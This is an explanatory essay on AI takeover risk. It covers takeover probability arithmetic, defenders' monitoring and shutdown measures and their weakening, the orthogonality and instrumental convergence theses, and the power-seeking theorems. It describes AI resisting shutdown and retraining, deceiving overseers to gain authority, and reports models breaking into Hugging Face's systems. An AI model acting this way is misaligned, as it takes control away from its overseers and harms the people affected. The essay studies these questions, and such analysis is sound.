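| Steps that all depend on how far ahead the AI is | 30% | 50% |

With three tries, an AI almost always succeeds if it is far ahead and almost always fails if it isn't, so the 50% in the bottom row is just the chance that it is far ahead.

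Retries help much less if a failure can get the AI shut down for good. Suppose people catch it and do so after half of its failures, on average. With independent steps and up to three tries at each, its chance of completing all five falls from 51% to 12%. But more than one AI might try. If twenty systems each had an independent 1 in 32 chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 47%, although people would presumably learn something from the first few failures.

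It is therefore a mistake to be reassured just because a takeover would require many steps. Carlsmith's estimate avoids the simplest form of this mistake, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But the same arithmetic gives no reason to think a takeover is likely. If we knew the AI was not far ahead, its chance of completing five steps, with one try at each, would be 1 in 100,000.

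### What defenders have on their side

Whether an AI is far ahead depends on its opponents, which would include other AI systems. If several companies had models of similar ability, Amodei's 50 million geniuses might face another 50 million watching for signs of trouble. By Bostrom's standard, an AI whose rivals could match it would have no superpowers. But competition between AI systems protects people only if the other systems side with them, and 80,000 Hours thinks different AI systems might unite against humanity.

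People can also unite against a threat. Napoleon defeated his enemies for years while they fought him separately or made peace one at a time. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden fought him together at Leipzig and won. A threat from an AI might bring rival governments together in the same way. But a coalition takes time to form, and an AI might prevent one by moving quickly or by offering some governments a better deal than others.

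An AI also depends on the physical world. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories with suppliers all over the world. An AI that wiped out humanity before it had robots to run and supply its data centres would soon stop running. Until it had those robots, it would need millions of people to keep going to work, and they could refuse. This protection would weaken as robots improved, and Amodei expects a country of geniuses to be able to speed up their development.

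Finally, defenders might catch the AI early, since a plan with many steps gives them many chances to notice something wrong. 80,000 Hours lists several methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and planting fake passwords that raise an alarm when a model tries to use them. Developers can also keep a shutdown switch where the model cannot change it. But 80,000 Hours also cites a UK AI Security Institute study, which found that present oversight methods are likely to become less reliable as AI advances unless developers take countermeasures. Whoever notices a problem must also be willing to act, and a company that depends on an AI for most of its income may be slow to switch it off because of one suspicious payment.

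## Does intelligence bring desires with it?

An AI could take any of these routes to power only if something moved it to try. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, denied that thinking could do this by itself: "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing". He held that a choice needs a desire as well as reasoning. He observed that the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things, but that people called their knowledge useless because the two men did not seek human goods.

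David Hume gave the classic argument for this view in 1739. A merchant adds up what he owes a supplier because he wants to pay the debt, and the total wouldn't move him to act if he didn't. The same is true of reasoning about causes. Someone who learns that a tree has delicious fruit won't climb it unless they want to eat. Hume concluded in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason is "the slave of the passions", because we use it to find the means to things we already want. He allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose means that won't work. But a person who makes neither mistake could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason.

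Hume also explained why people often think otherwise. Some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. Someone who pays into a pension every month may seem to act on reason alone, but they wouldn't do it if they didn't care what happened to them in old age.

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that beliefs can't motivate without desires, though *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* questions whether Hume's own view fits it. Both sides of the dispute about superintelligence rely on something like this theory. Sceptics infer that a superintelligence need not want anything, while Bostrom infers that it could want almost anything.

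### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated and named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal because they meet at right angles. A point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along the other. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible.

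The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do move people to act without a desire. A superintelligence might never form those beliefs, or it might have desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be good at planning, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

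Cegłowski rejects the thesis in the same talk as his example of Hawking and the cat, which is on his site, Idle Words. He argues that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a superintelligent paperclip-maker would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. MIRI replied that a company can be very complicated and still pursue one simple aim, its own financial value. The comparison is imperfect because a company consists of people with many other motives. But the thesis only requires that a single-minded superintelligence be possible, and Cegłowski gives no reason to think it isn't.

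The orthogonality thesis establishes only what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is almost always sorted by suit. Similarly, to know which goals a superintelligence is likely to have, we would need to know how people had made it. The thesis refutes claims that a superintelligence must be kind or must be hostile.

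### Is the wish to dominate a product of evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. His argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. The goal is no part of the intelligence.
3. People want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, which is a competition, gave them those goals along with their intelligence.
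4. An AI comes from designers, who need not give it such goals.

Pinker concludes that a superintelligence might not want to dominate anyone. He compares the fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off our cattle. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly holds that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI with a will to survive.

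*Don't Fear the Terminator*, by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, supports the third premise with evidence from animals. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have children, so we associate it with dominance. But intelligence is only one useful adaptation among many, like horns or claws, and other clever animals use it differently. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

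The elephants are good evidence for this, since nobody thinks that the males fight because they are cleverer. The fourth premise is more doubtful. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI does undergo a kind of natural selection, because competing companies and armed forces keep and copy the systems that serve them best. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes this argument but argues that AI is more like a domesticated animal, which people breed to be cooperative. But domestication is reassuring only if breeders want gentle animals. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might prefer an aggressive AI for similar reasons.

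Even if all four premises are true, they show only that designers could leave out the wish to dominate. To argue that a real AI would behave well, Pinker adds that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, so a brilliant AI would not flood a town just because someone had told it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. This fits badly with his second premise, because if goals are not part of intelligence, the goal of doing what people mean is not part of it either. A civil servant, for example, can understand exactly what a minister wants and still not do it.

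### The idle roommate

Cegłowski once had a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met and who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski takes this as evidence that great intelligence need not come with any wish to improve oneself or conquer anything. He suggests that an AI might do very little except persuade people to bring it brownies.

One such roommate proves that a brilliant person can be idle, but not that a brilliant AI would be, because people choose which AI systems to build and keep. MIRI pointed out that companies can make money from systems that solve many kinds of practical problems, and have no comparable reason to develop one that only plays World of Warcraft. If a company trained an idle AI by accident, it would presumably retrain or scrap it.

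But a company that doesn't want an idle AI doesn't necessarily want an ambitious one. Most employers would be happy with someone who worked hard and had no interest in running the firm. MIRI thought that AI would tend to be ambitious anyway, because it is easier to write a formula for getting as much as possible of something than one for being content with enough. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2017, because developers train language models on text and then reward the behaviour they like, rather than writing the models' goals as formulas.

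### Wanting power without loving it

Pinker, LeCun and Zador give good reasons to doubt that intelligence brings a love of power, but people also seek many things they don't love. Bostrom observes that nobody would say a typical person has a "drive" to fill in their tax return, yet most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with everything else they want. An AI might likewise seek power as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps with something else.

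*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a 2019 online argument about the article, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun by imagining a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. According to the extract in Parlons Futur, Russell said the robot would need no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

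Cegłowski's idle AI also illustrates the point, because it wants only brownies but already uses its powers of persuasion to control the people who bring them. Even Cegłowski's roommate would presumably have got up to pay the electricity bill if the power company had threatened to cut off the power to his computer.

The sceptics are right that a superintelligence would not have to inherit the human desire for dominance, but it might still seek power. That depends on whether more power would help it achieve most of the goals it might have.

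### Would a superintelligence see what is good?

Some philosophers are more optimistic than Hume about what reason can do. If a superintelligence reasons better than people about everything, it should reason better about right and wrong, and it might then act on what it discovers.

The philosopher Leonard Dung examines two versions of this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The first, from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that people can ask whether their own goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and would realise that paperclips are not worth devoting a life to. The second, from Peter Railton, is that moral and general learning may depend on each other, and he points to the mental deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers who tried to remove an AI's moral sensitivity might damage its other abilities.

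The other version, from Olle Häggström, has three premises. The first is that there are objective moral truths. The second is that these truths can be known, so a superintelligence would know them. The third, known as moral internalism, is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together these imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

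Each premise has considerable support among metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality). In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists, so the real share is probably lower.

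Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis is about what a superintelligence wants, and is compatible with its being an expert on ethics. It could write the best papers in the field without caring about their conclusions. If it wanted only paperclips, it could consider whether they were worth wanting, but it would have no motive to change its mind, because it would expect fewer paperclips if it did.

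One objection is that people change their most basic goals after thinking about them. Dung answers that human final goals may really be basic drives, and that nobody reasons their way out of wanting to eat or breathe. This is not very convincing, because some people come to care about the suffering of animals after reading a book about it, which is hard to explain as a way of satisfying basic drives like these. Dung also answers, more safely, that AI may differ from people in this respect.

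He answers Häggström with the example of an amoralist, someone who understands moral theory perfectly but feels no motivation to act on it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could be a professor of moral philosophy. They say only that when the professor calls something wrong, it isn't a genuine moral judgement, because the motivation is missing. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this doesn't make the superintelligence any less dangerous.

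These replies show that a superintelligence could be immoral, but Railton's suggestion is harder to dismiss because it concerns what is likely. Dung objects that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward they specify. Programs trained to score highly in video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended, and their skill did not lead them to stop. But Dung leaves open whether a system could become good at a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it pursued. Developers also train language models on an enormous amount of moral argument, which the game programs never encountered. Moral insight might therefore influence a superintelligence's motives, though we have no grounds for relying on it.

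### Does skill at long tasks amount to wanting?

Hume's view that motives are something added to intelligence may be misleading for systems that carry out long projects. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the ability to finish such projects and the tendency to want things are more or less the same thing.

He defines wanting entirely by behaviour. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say so, whatever was going on inside it.

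Soares argues that long projects run into surprises, and that a system can't plan for them all in advance because there are too many possibilities. A research project with thirty experiments, each with two possible results, could unfold in over a billion ways. The system therefore has to decide again what to do after each result. If it changed targets with every surprise, it would never finish. So a system that reliably finishes long projects must keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

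Soares also claims, with what he admits is less support, that the target need not be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but they came to want good food, warm nights and admiring friends, and their descendants invented birth control. He warns that an AI that had picked up the wrong target in a similar way would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

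Soares and Yudkowsky repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that they make no claim about feelings, only that a sufficiently capable AI will behave as though it wants things. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepts that an AI intent on destroying humanity could do it, but disputes the idea that AI should be treated as having preferences.

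A little evidence links persistence to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposed that abilities such as persistence and adaptability come before such success, and devised simple tests of them. Agents' scores on one test of adaptability had a 0.95 correlation with their scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. But better models tend to do better at everything, which could produce much of this correlation. And an agent that can adapt its methods to reach a target may still drop the target as soon as someone asks it to.

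### A chess program, a planner and an agent

Wanting in Soares's sense is a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature in all sorts of weather, and *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats this as an extremely simple relative of wanting. But a thermostat doesn't predict anything or search for a way to succeed, and if its thermometer sticks, it keeps acting on the stuck reading.

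A strong chess program predicts and searches, steering the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Soares counts this as a kind of wanting. But if an opponent who is about to lose unplugs the computer, the program does nothing to prevent it, because its calculations cover only legal chess moves. Great skill at planning can therefore go with a goal that is limited to the game.

Suppose a system writes plans on request. Asked how to open a bakery, it produces a good plan, including what to do if the ovens arrive late. Asked next how to drive the same bakery out of business, it plans equally well. The researcher Paul Christiano raised this kind of case against Soares in the discussion in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X may be just as good at doing so for Y, in which case it wants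 neither. Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". If a new instruction is enough to change what a system wants, people can control the system, but the argument for danger depends on their being unable to.

Soares's defenders answered that a system which wants whatever its user tells it to want still wants something, and that whether people can see and control its aims is a separate question. That is a reasonable use of "want", but it concedes most of what Christiano was arguing for. The planner also becomes harder to classify if its user comes back every hour, reports what happened and follows the next piece of advice without understanding it. Together they then pursue the bakery's success as persistently as any agent, although the user supplies the goal and can still walk away.

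Finally, suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records to a new database by Friday. When the new server is full, the agent rents more space. When its password expires, it asks for another. When a colleague's program overwrites half the records, it restores them from a backup. Like a self-driving car that tries another street, the agent clearly has a motive, and in Soares's sense it wants to move the records.

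But its motive may still be modest. It may last only until the job is done on Friday, or not even that long. One participant in the same discussion imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour's work on how well it seemed to serve the final aim. Such an AI might care only about doing an hour's work that the person would approve of.

The agent may also have other motives that limit what it will do to get the records moved. According to a later review of Soares's essay, an AI could want to finish a long project and also want to be honest and helpful, and the second want could win when they conflict. Similarly, a good builder works around rain, late bricks and a broken mixer for months, but stops if the client cancels the job, because a good builder doesn't treat the client's decision as an obstacle to overcome.

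Soares's argument gives no reason to think that every capable agent would be unlike the builder, but skill at long tasks doesn't guarantee the builder's restraint either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's computers showed no such restraint, though getting the answers to a test is a far more limited aim than ruling the world.

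## Why might power be useful for almost any goal?

OpenAI's models apparently broke into Hugging Face's computers only as a means to an end. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that some means help with almost any goal, so we can expect a capable agent to want them even if we know nothing about its ultimate goals. Most people reason this way about money. If you drop a £20 note in a busy street, you can expect a stranger to pick it up, even if you don't know what they would spend it on.

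### From basic drives to a general thesis

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. This robot could plan actions in the real world, unlike a chess program that considers only legal moves. Omohundro argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for people's safety.

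He called such tendencies "basic drives". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains them as actions that serve a goal indirectly, by making the agent better able to achieve it. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, and it chooses better moves with more computing power. It would also resist attempts to change its goal, because it judges every plan by its current goal and would win fewer chess games if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts.

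Bostrom stated the general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, the 2012 paper in which he also named the orthogonality thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five means that he thought would help with a wide range of goals:

- Self-preservation: continuing to exist.
- Goal-content integrity: keeping its present goals.
- Cognitive enhancement: becoming better at thinking.
- Technological perfection: having better tools.
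- Resource acquisition: gaining materials, energy, money and so on.

Later writers added another means, keeping one's options open. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many, if not all, of these means are forms of power.

There are exceptions to the idea that an agent will want to preserve its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals at all.

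Bostrom's statement of the thesis also combines the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success with the separate claim that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

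So power can be useful to an agent that has no good reason to seek it. Whether seeking it is worthwhile depends on the choices the agent faces, and several researchers have tried to specify those choices mathematically.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent's world as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, like the squares on a game board. In each state it chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which is what the agent gains by being there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The team kept the states and the effects of actions fixed and asked what optimal policies would do as the rewards varied.

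They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent starting in a given state could do on average:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards.
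- γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a robot has to choose between shutting down and continuing. If it shuts down, it stays off for good. If it continues, it can spend the rest of time sorting parcels, watering plants or counting grains of sand. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four endings an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the robot cares only about how it ends up, it will shut down only when shutdown has the highest reward. Each ending is equally likely to have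 the highest reward, so continuing is best with probability 3/4. If continuing leads to a choice among n endings, this probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten endings and 99% for ninety-nine.

Continuing also gives the robot more power. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, while the state where the robot chooses among three endings has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

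Turner and colleagues started from any reward function and considered every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, so they didn't need to assume that rewards are independent or uniform. Suppose the robot's four endings are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, and one of the other endings gets it in the remaining 18. In the proof, they take each order that favours shutdown and swap shutdown's reward with that of the parcels, the plants or the sand. Each swap gives a different order that favours continuing. When the team write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these rearrangements, whichever numbers we start with.

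Their general theorem is weaker than the example suggests, but it covers far more situations. If the long-run futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Being shut down usually leaves an agent only one future, so agents that maximise their average reward would tend to avoid it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the majority grows with the number of copies. They suggest that walking straight into a ghost in the video game Pac-Man would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

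None of this is true by definition, because the most powerful position isn't always the best one to move to. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which an agent can move to a position with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. Moving to the less powerful position is best for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful one is usually a detour. Similarly, a large airport may have flights to more places than a small one, but most travellers from a nearby town may still reach their destinations faster from the small one.

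The original theorem also covers only agents that choose perfectly, which no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli replaced perfection with a condition they call retargetability. Roughly, a decision-making process is retargetable if, whenever it leads to one of a small group of outcomes, different goals would have made it lead to one of a larger group instead. An agent that always presses the same button, whatever its goals, is not retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing program, was not retargetable either when it played the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It never left the first room, so rewarding it for treasure in other rooms could not have drawn it there. A program that could explore the whole level would go for whichever treasure was worth most, and most of the treasure is outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more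 retargetable. If they are right, these tendencies will become stronger as AI improves.

### Do the counts tell us anything about real AI?

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but denies that they support fears of an AI takeover. He first objects that the proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the fear is that AI will disempower people. Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. An agent could seek power in their sense to save the whales. It might even lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents left to deal with.

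The best reply to Thorstad is that resisting shutdown is already part of the problem, since people who can't shut an AI down have lost an important kind of control over it. An agent that people can switch off can be sure of staying on only if it removes their ability to do so or any wish to. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. An AI that wants to stay on and engineers who want to turn it off are in this second situation. The reply doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because an agent could protect itself from its engineers without seeking to rule anyone, and how much power it would want is a separate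 question.

Thorstad also argues that we can reverse the count by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 12 states and the robot still has three possible endings outside it. The chance that the best of the 15 is outside is then 3/15, or 20%, so by the earlier reasoning most robots would choose Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

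Defenders of the theorem can answer that we should count only differences the agent might care about. A robot with a goal concerning parcels, plants or sand in the outside world would give all 12 dreams the same reward, because none of them affects anything outside. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and continuing is again best with probability 3/4. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem allows for this, because it can exclude goals we consider implausible, such as a strong preference for one particular dream. But we then have to decide what an agent might care about before we start counting, and the theorem provides no way to do that. If the robot cared only about whether it was on or off, its three endings outside would also count as one, and continuing would be best with probability 1/2.

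Finally, Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any actual agent from facts about rearranged goals. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways of rearranging those numbers favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because nobody shuffled his values at random. Similarly, an agent that is content to shut down may be the result of good training rather than luck. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) objects that the theorems describe what would happen if designers used no judgement, when we want to know what will happen given the choices they make.

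This is the most serious of his objections, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking. Read this way, the theorem is a warning about mistakes. If designers miss their intended goal by a wide margin and in no particular direction, the agent will probably end up with a goal that favours staying on. But a mistake could also be small. A robot that waters the plants slightly too often has a goal its designers didn't intend, and it may still shut down whenever they ask. We can learn which kind of mistake to expect only from evidence about training.

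### What random desires would favour

Gallow asked what we could predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, if its desires were selected at random from all possible desires. Sia gives a value to every way the world might turn out. We are equally uncertain about each of these values, and learning one would not help us predict the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their likelihood.

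In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one would bring Sia vast resources. Gallow gives the example of a Sia that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

He did find three biases, which make Sia somewhat more likely to choose some acts than others:

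- Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance.
- Sia tends to keep its present desires, as Bostrom predicted.
- Sia tends to favour acts that give it more choices later.

The first and least obvious bias is toward acts with certain results. Suppose one act has a certain result, and two others each depend on a coin toss. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two random values, so it is less often very high or very low than the single value of a certain result. The best of several acts usually has a very high value, so the certain result is more likely to be the best. If the values follow a bell curve, Sia chooses it about 37% of the time, rather than the third of the time expected with no bias.

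The bias towards more choices arises because more of Sia's possible plans begin with an act that leaves many choices open, so the best plan is more likely to begin with one. This explains how Gallow's results fit with the theorem about shutdown. Sorting parcels for ever, watering plants and counting sand each beat shutting down for only half of random goals. But a robot that continues can pick the best of the three, which beats shutting down for three quarters of random goals.

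These two biases can conflict, since an act that leaves more choices open may also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources. He also denies that having more choices is the same as having power in any ordinary sense. A retired general can choose among far more ways to spend the day than a general at war, but has much less power. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

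Gallow's negative results depend heavily on the assumption that we can't infer anything about the value of one possible world from the value of another. This leaves out the patterns that real goals usually have. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one at least as much, and steel and factories are useful again and again for goals like that. Other patterns would make resources useless, as they are to the Sia that only wants to deliver milk.

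### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow or Thorstad, and he set out to prove a version of it that doesn't depend on rewards at each step. In his model, an agent makes choices and meets chance events along a decision tree until it reaches a final outcome. He uses "lottery" to mean the probabilities of the possible outcomes. For example, someone who will go on holiday to Rome or Oslo depending on a coin toss has a lottery with a 50% chance of each. Different strategies can lead to different lotteries, and an agent has more power when it can reach a larger set of them.

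Tarsney's agent also maximises expected utility and has random goals. The process that generates its goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of preferences, and have no chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is a weakly convergent goal if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to.

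"Larger" can mean at least four things, and the strength of convergence depends on which we choose. In the table, a traveller has won a holiday in Rome, Oslo or Cairo and must collect it from Office A or Office B. Office B always gives the traveller more power. We calculated the percentages by assuming that the traveller values each city at an independent random number between 0 and 1, and tosses a coin if the offices are equally good.

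| What "more power" means | Office A | Office B | Chance of choosing B | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: B offers every lottery that A does, and more | Choose Rome or Oslo | Choose any of the three | 67% | Strict |
| Interiority: B extends A's set of lotteries in every direction | An equal chance of each city | Raise one city's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others | 100% | Absolute |
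| Permuted inclusion: as inclusion, but only after we swap the names of some outcomes | Rome 1/2, Oslo 1/3, Cairo 1/6 | Either Rome 1/3, Oslo 1/2, Cairo 1/6, or Rome 1/6, Oslo 2/3, Cairo 1/6 | 50% | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: as interiority, but only after we swap the names of some outcomes | Rome 50%, Oslo 25%, Cairo 25% | Oslo 50%, Rome 25%, Cairo 25%, with the right to move 10 percentage points from any city to any other | 63% | Strict |

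In the first row, a traveller whose favourite is Cairo chooses Office B, and anyone else is equally happy with either. In the second row, every traveller with a preference does better at Office B, because they can make their favourite city more likely. An agent in that position would give something up, or run a small risk, to get the extra power.

The third row, adapted from Tarsney's example, shows that extra options can fail to attract anyone new. Both of Office B's lotteries make Oslo more likely than Rome, so only travellers who prefer Oslo choose Office B, and they would have chosen it without the second lottery. In the fourth row, Office B also attracts some travellers who slightly prefer Rome, because they value the right to adjust the odds more than a better chance of Rome.

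These results give some support to the older lists. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible goal.

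Tarsney finds support for survival where Gallow found no bias towards it, because Tarsney assumes that a living agent can bring about whatever its death would have brought about. This assumption is only approximately true. For example, an agent that wants to free its computer for someone else can't do so while still running on it.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority can rarely rank the options. The two permuted definitions rank more pairs of options but still leave many unranked. Tarsney proved that no better definition could rank every pair. Suppose two restaurants offer the same four dishes. The first lets a diner rule out one dish and serves one of the other three at random. The second lets the diner name a favourite, which arrives with probability 1/2, while each of the other dishes arrives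 with probability 1/6.

A diner who would enjoy anything except liver should choose the first restaurant, where they can be sure of avoiding it. At the second, the chance of getting liver is 1/6. A diner who enjoys only lobster should choose the second, where the chance of lobster is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Suppose we don't know which dishes a diner likes. If nearly all diners are easy to please, nearly all will choose the first restaurant, and if nearly all are fussy, nearly all will choose the second. Either could be true even if no dish is more popular than any other. Ranking one restaurant above the other would therefore be wrong for one of these populations, and ranking them equally would be wrong for both. So no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. To predict their choices in such cases, we have to know something about where their goals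 came from. Tarsney thinks this problem matters less for agents that could gain almost complete power.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs show that when an agent can keep more options open without giving anything up, and the options differ in ways it might care about, doing so is best for most of the goals it could have. They show much less about cases in which the agent must give something up to gain power.

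Most of the proofs also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that capable agents must do this because they could otherwise be exploited. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments from instrumental convergence tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas real agents have to make trade-offs. People who want to lose weight, for example, eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their goal when they are less hungry. The proofs can still apply to an agent with several goals, since it can maximise expected utility while giving each goal a fixed weight. But they don't obviously apply to an agent whose priorities shift with its circumstances.

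Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose an AI could come to manage a company either by earning the directors' trust or by deceiving them. If it cares only about managing the company, and deception would bring it wider authority, then deception gives it everything that honesty would and more. But if it also cares about how it got the job, then getting it honestly and getting it by deceit are different outcomes, and deception no longer gives it everything that honesty would. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but replies that if we are ignorant of its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely.

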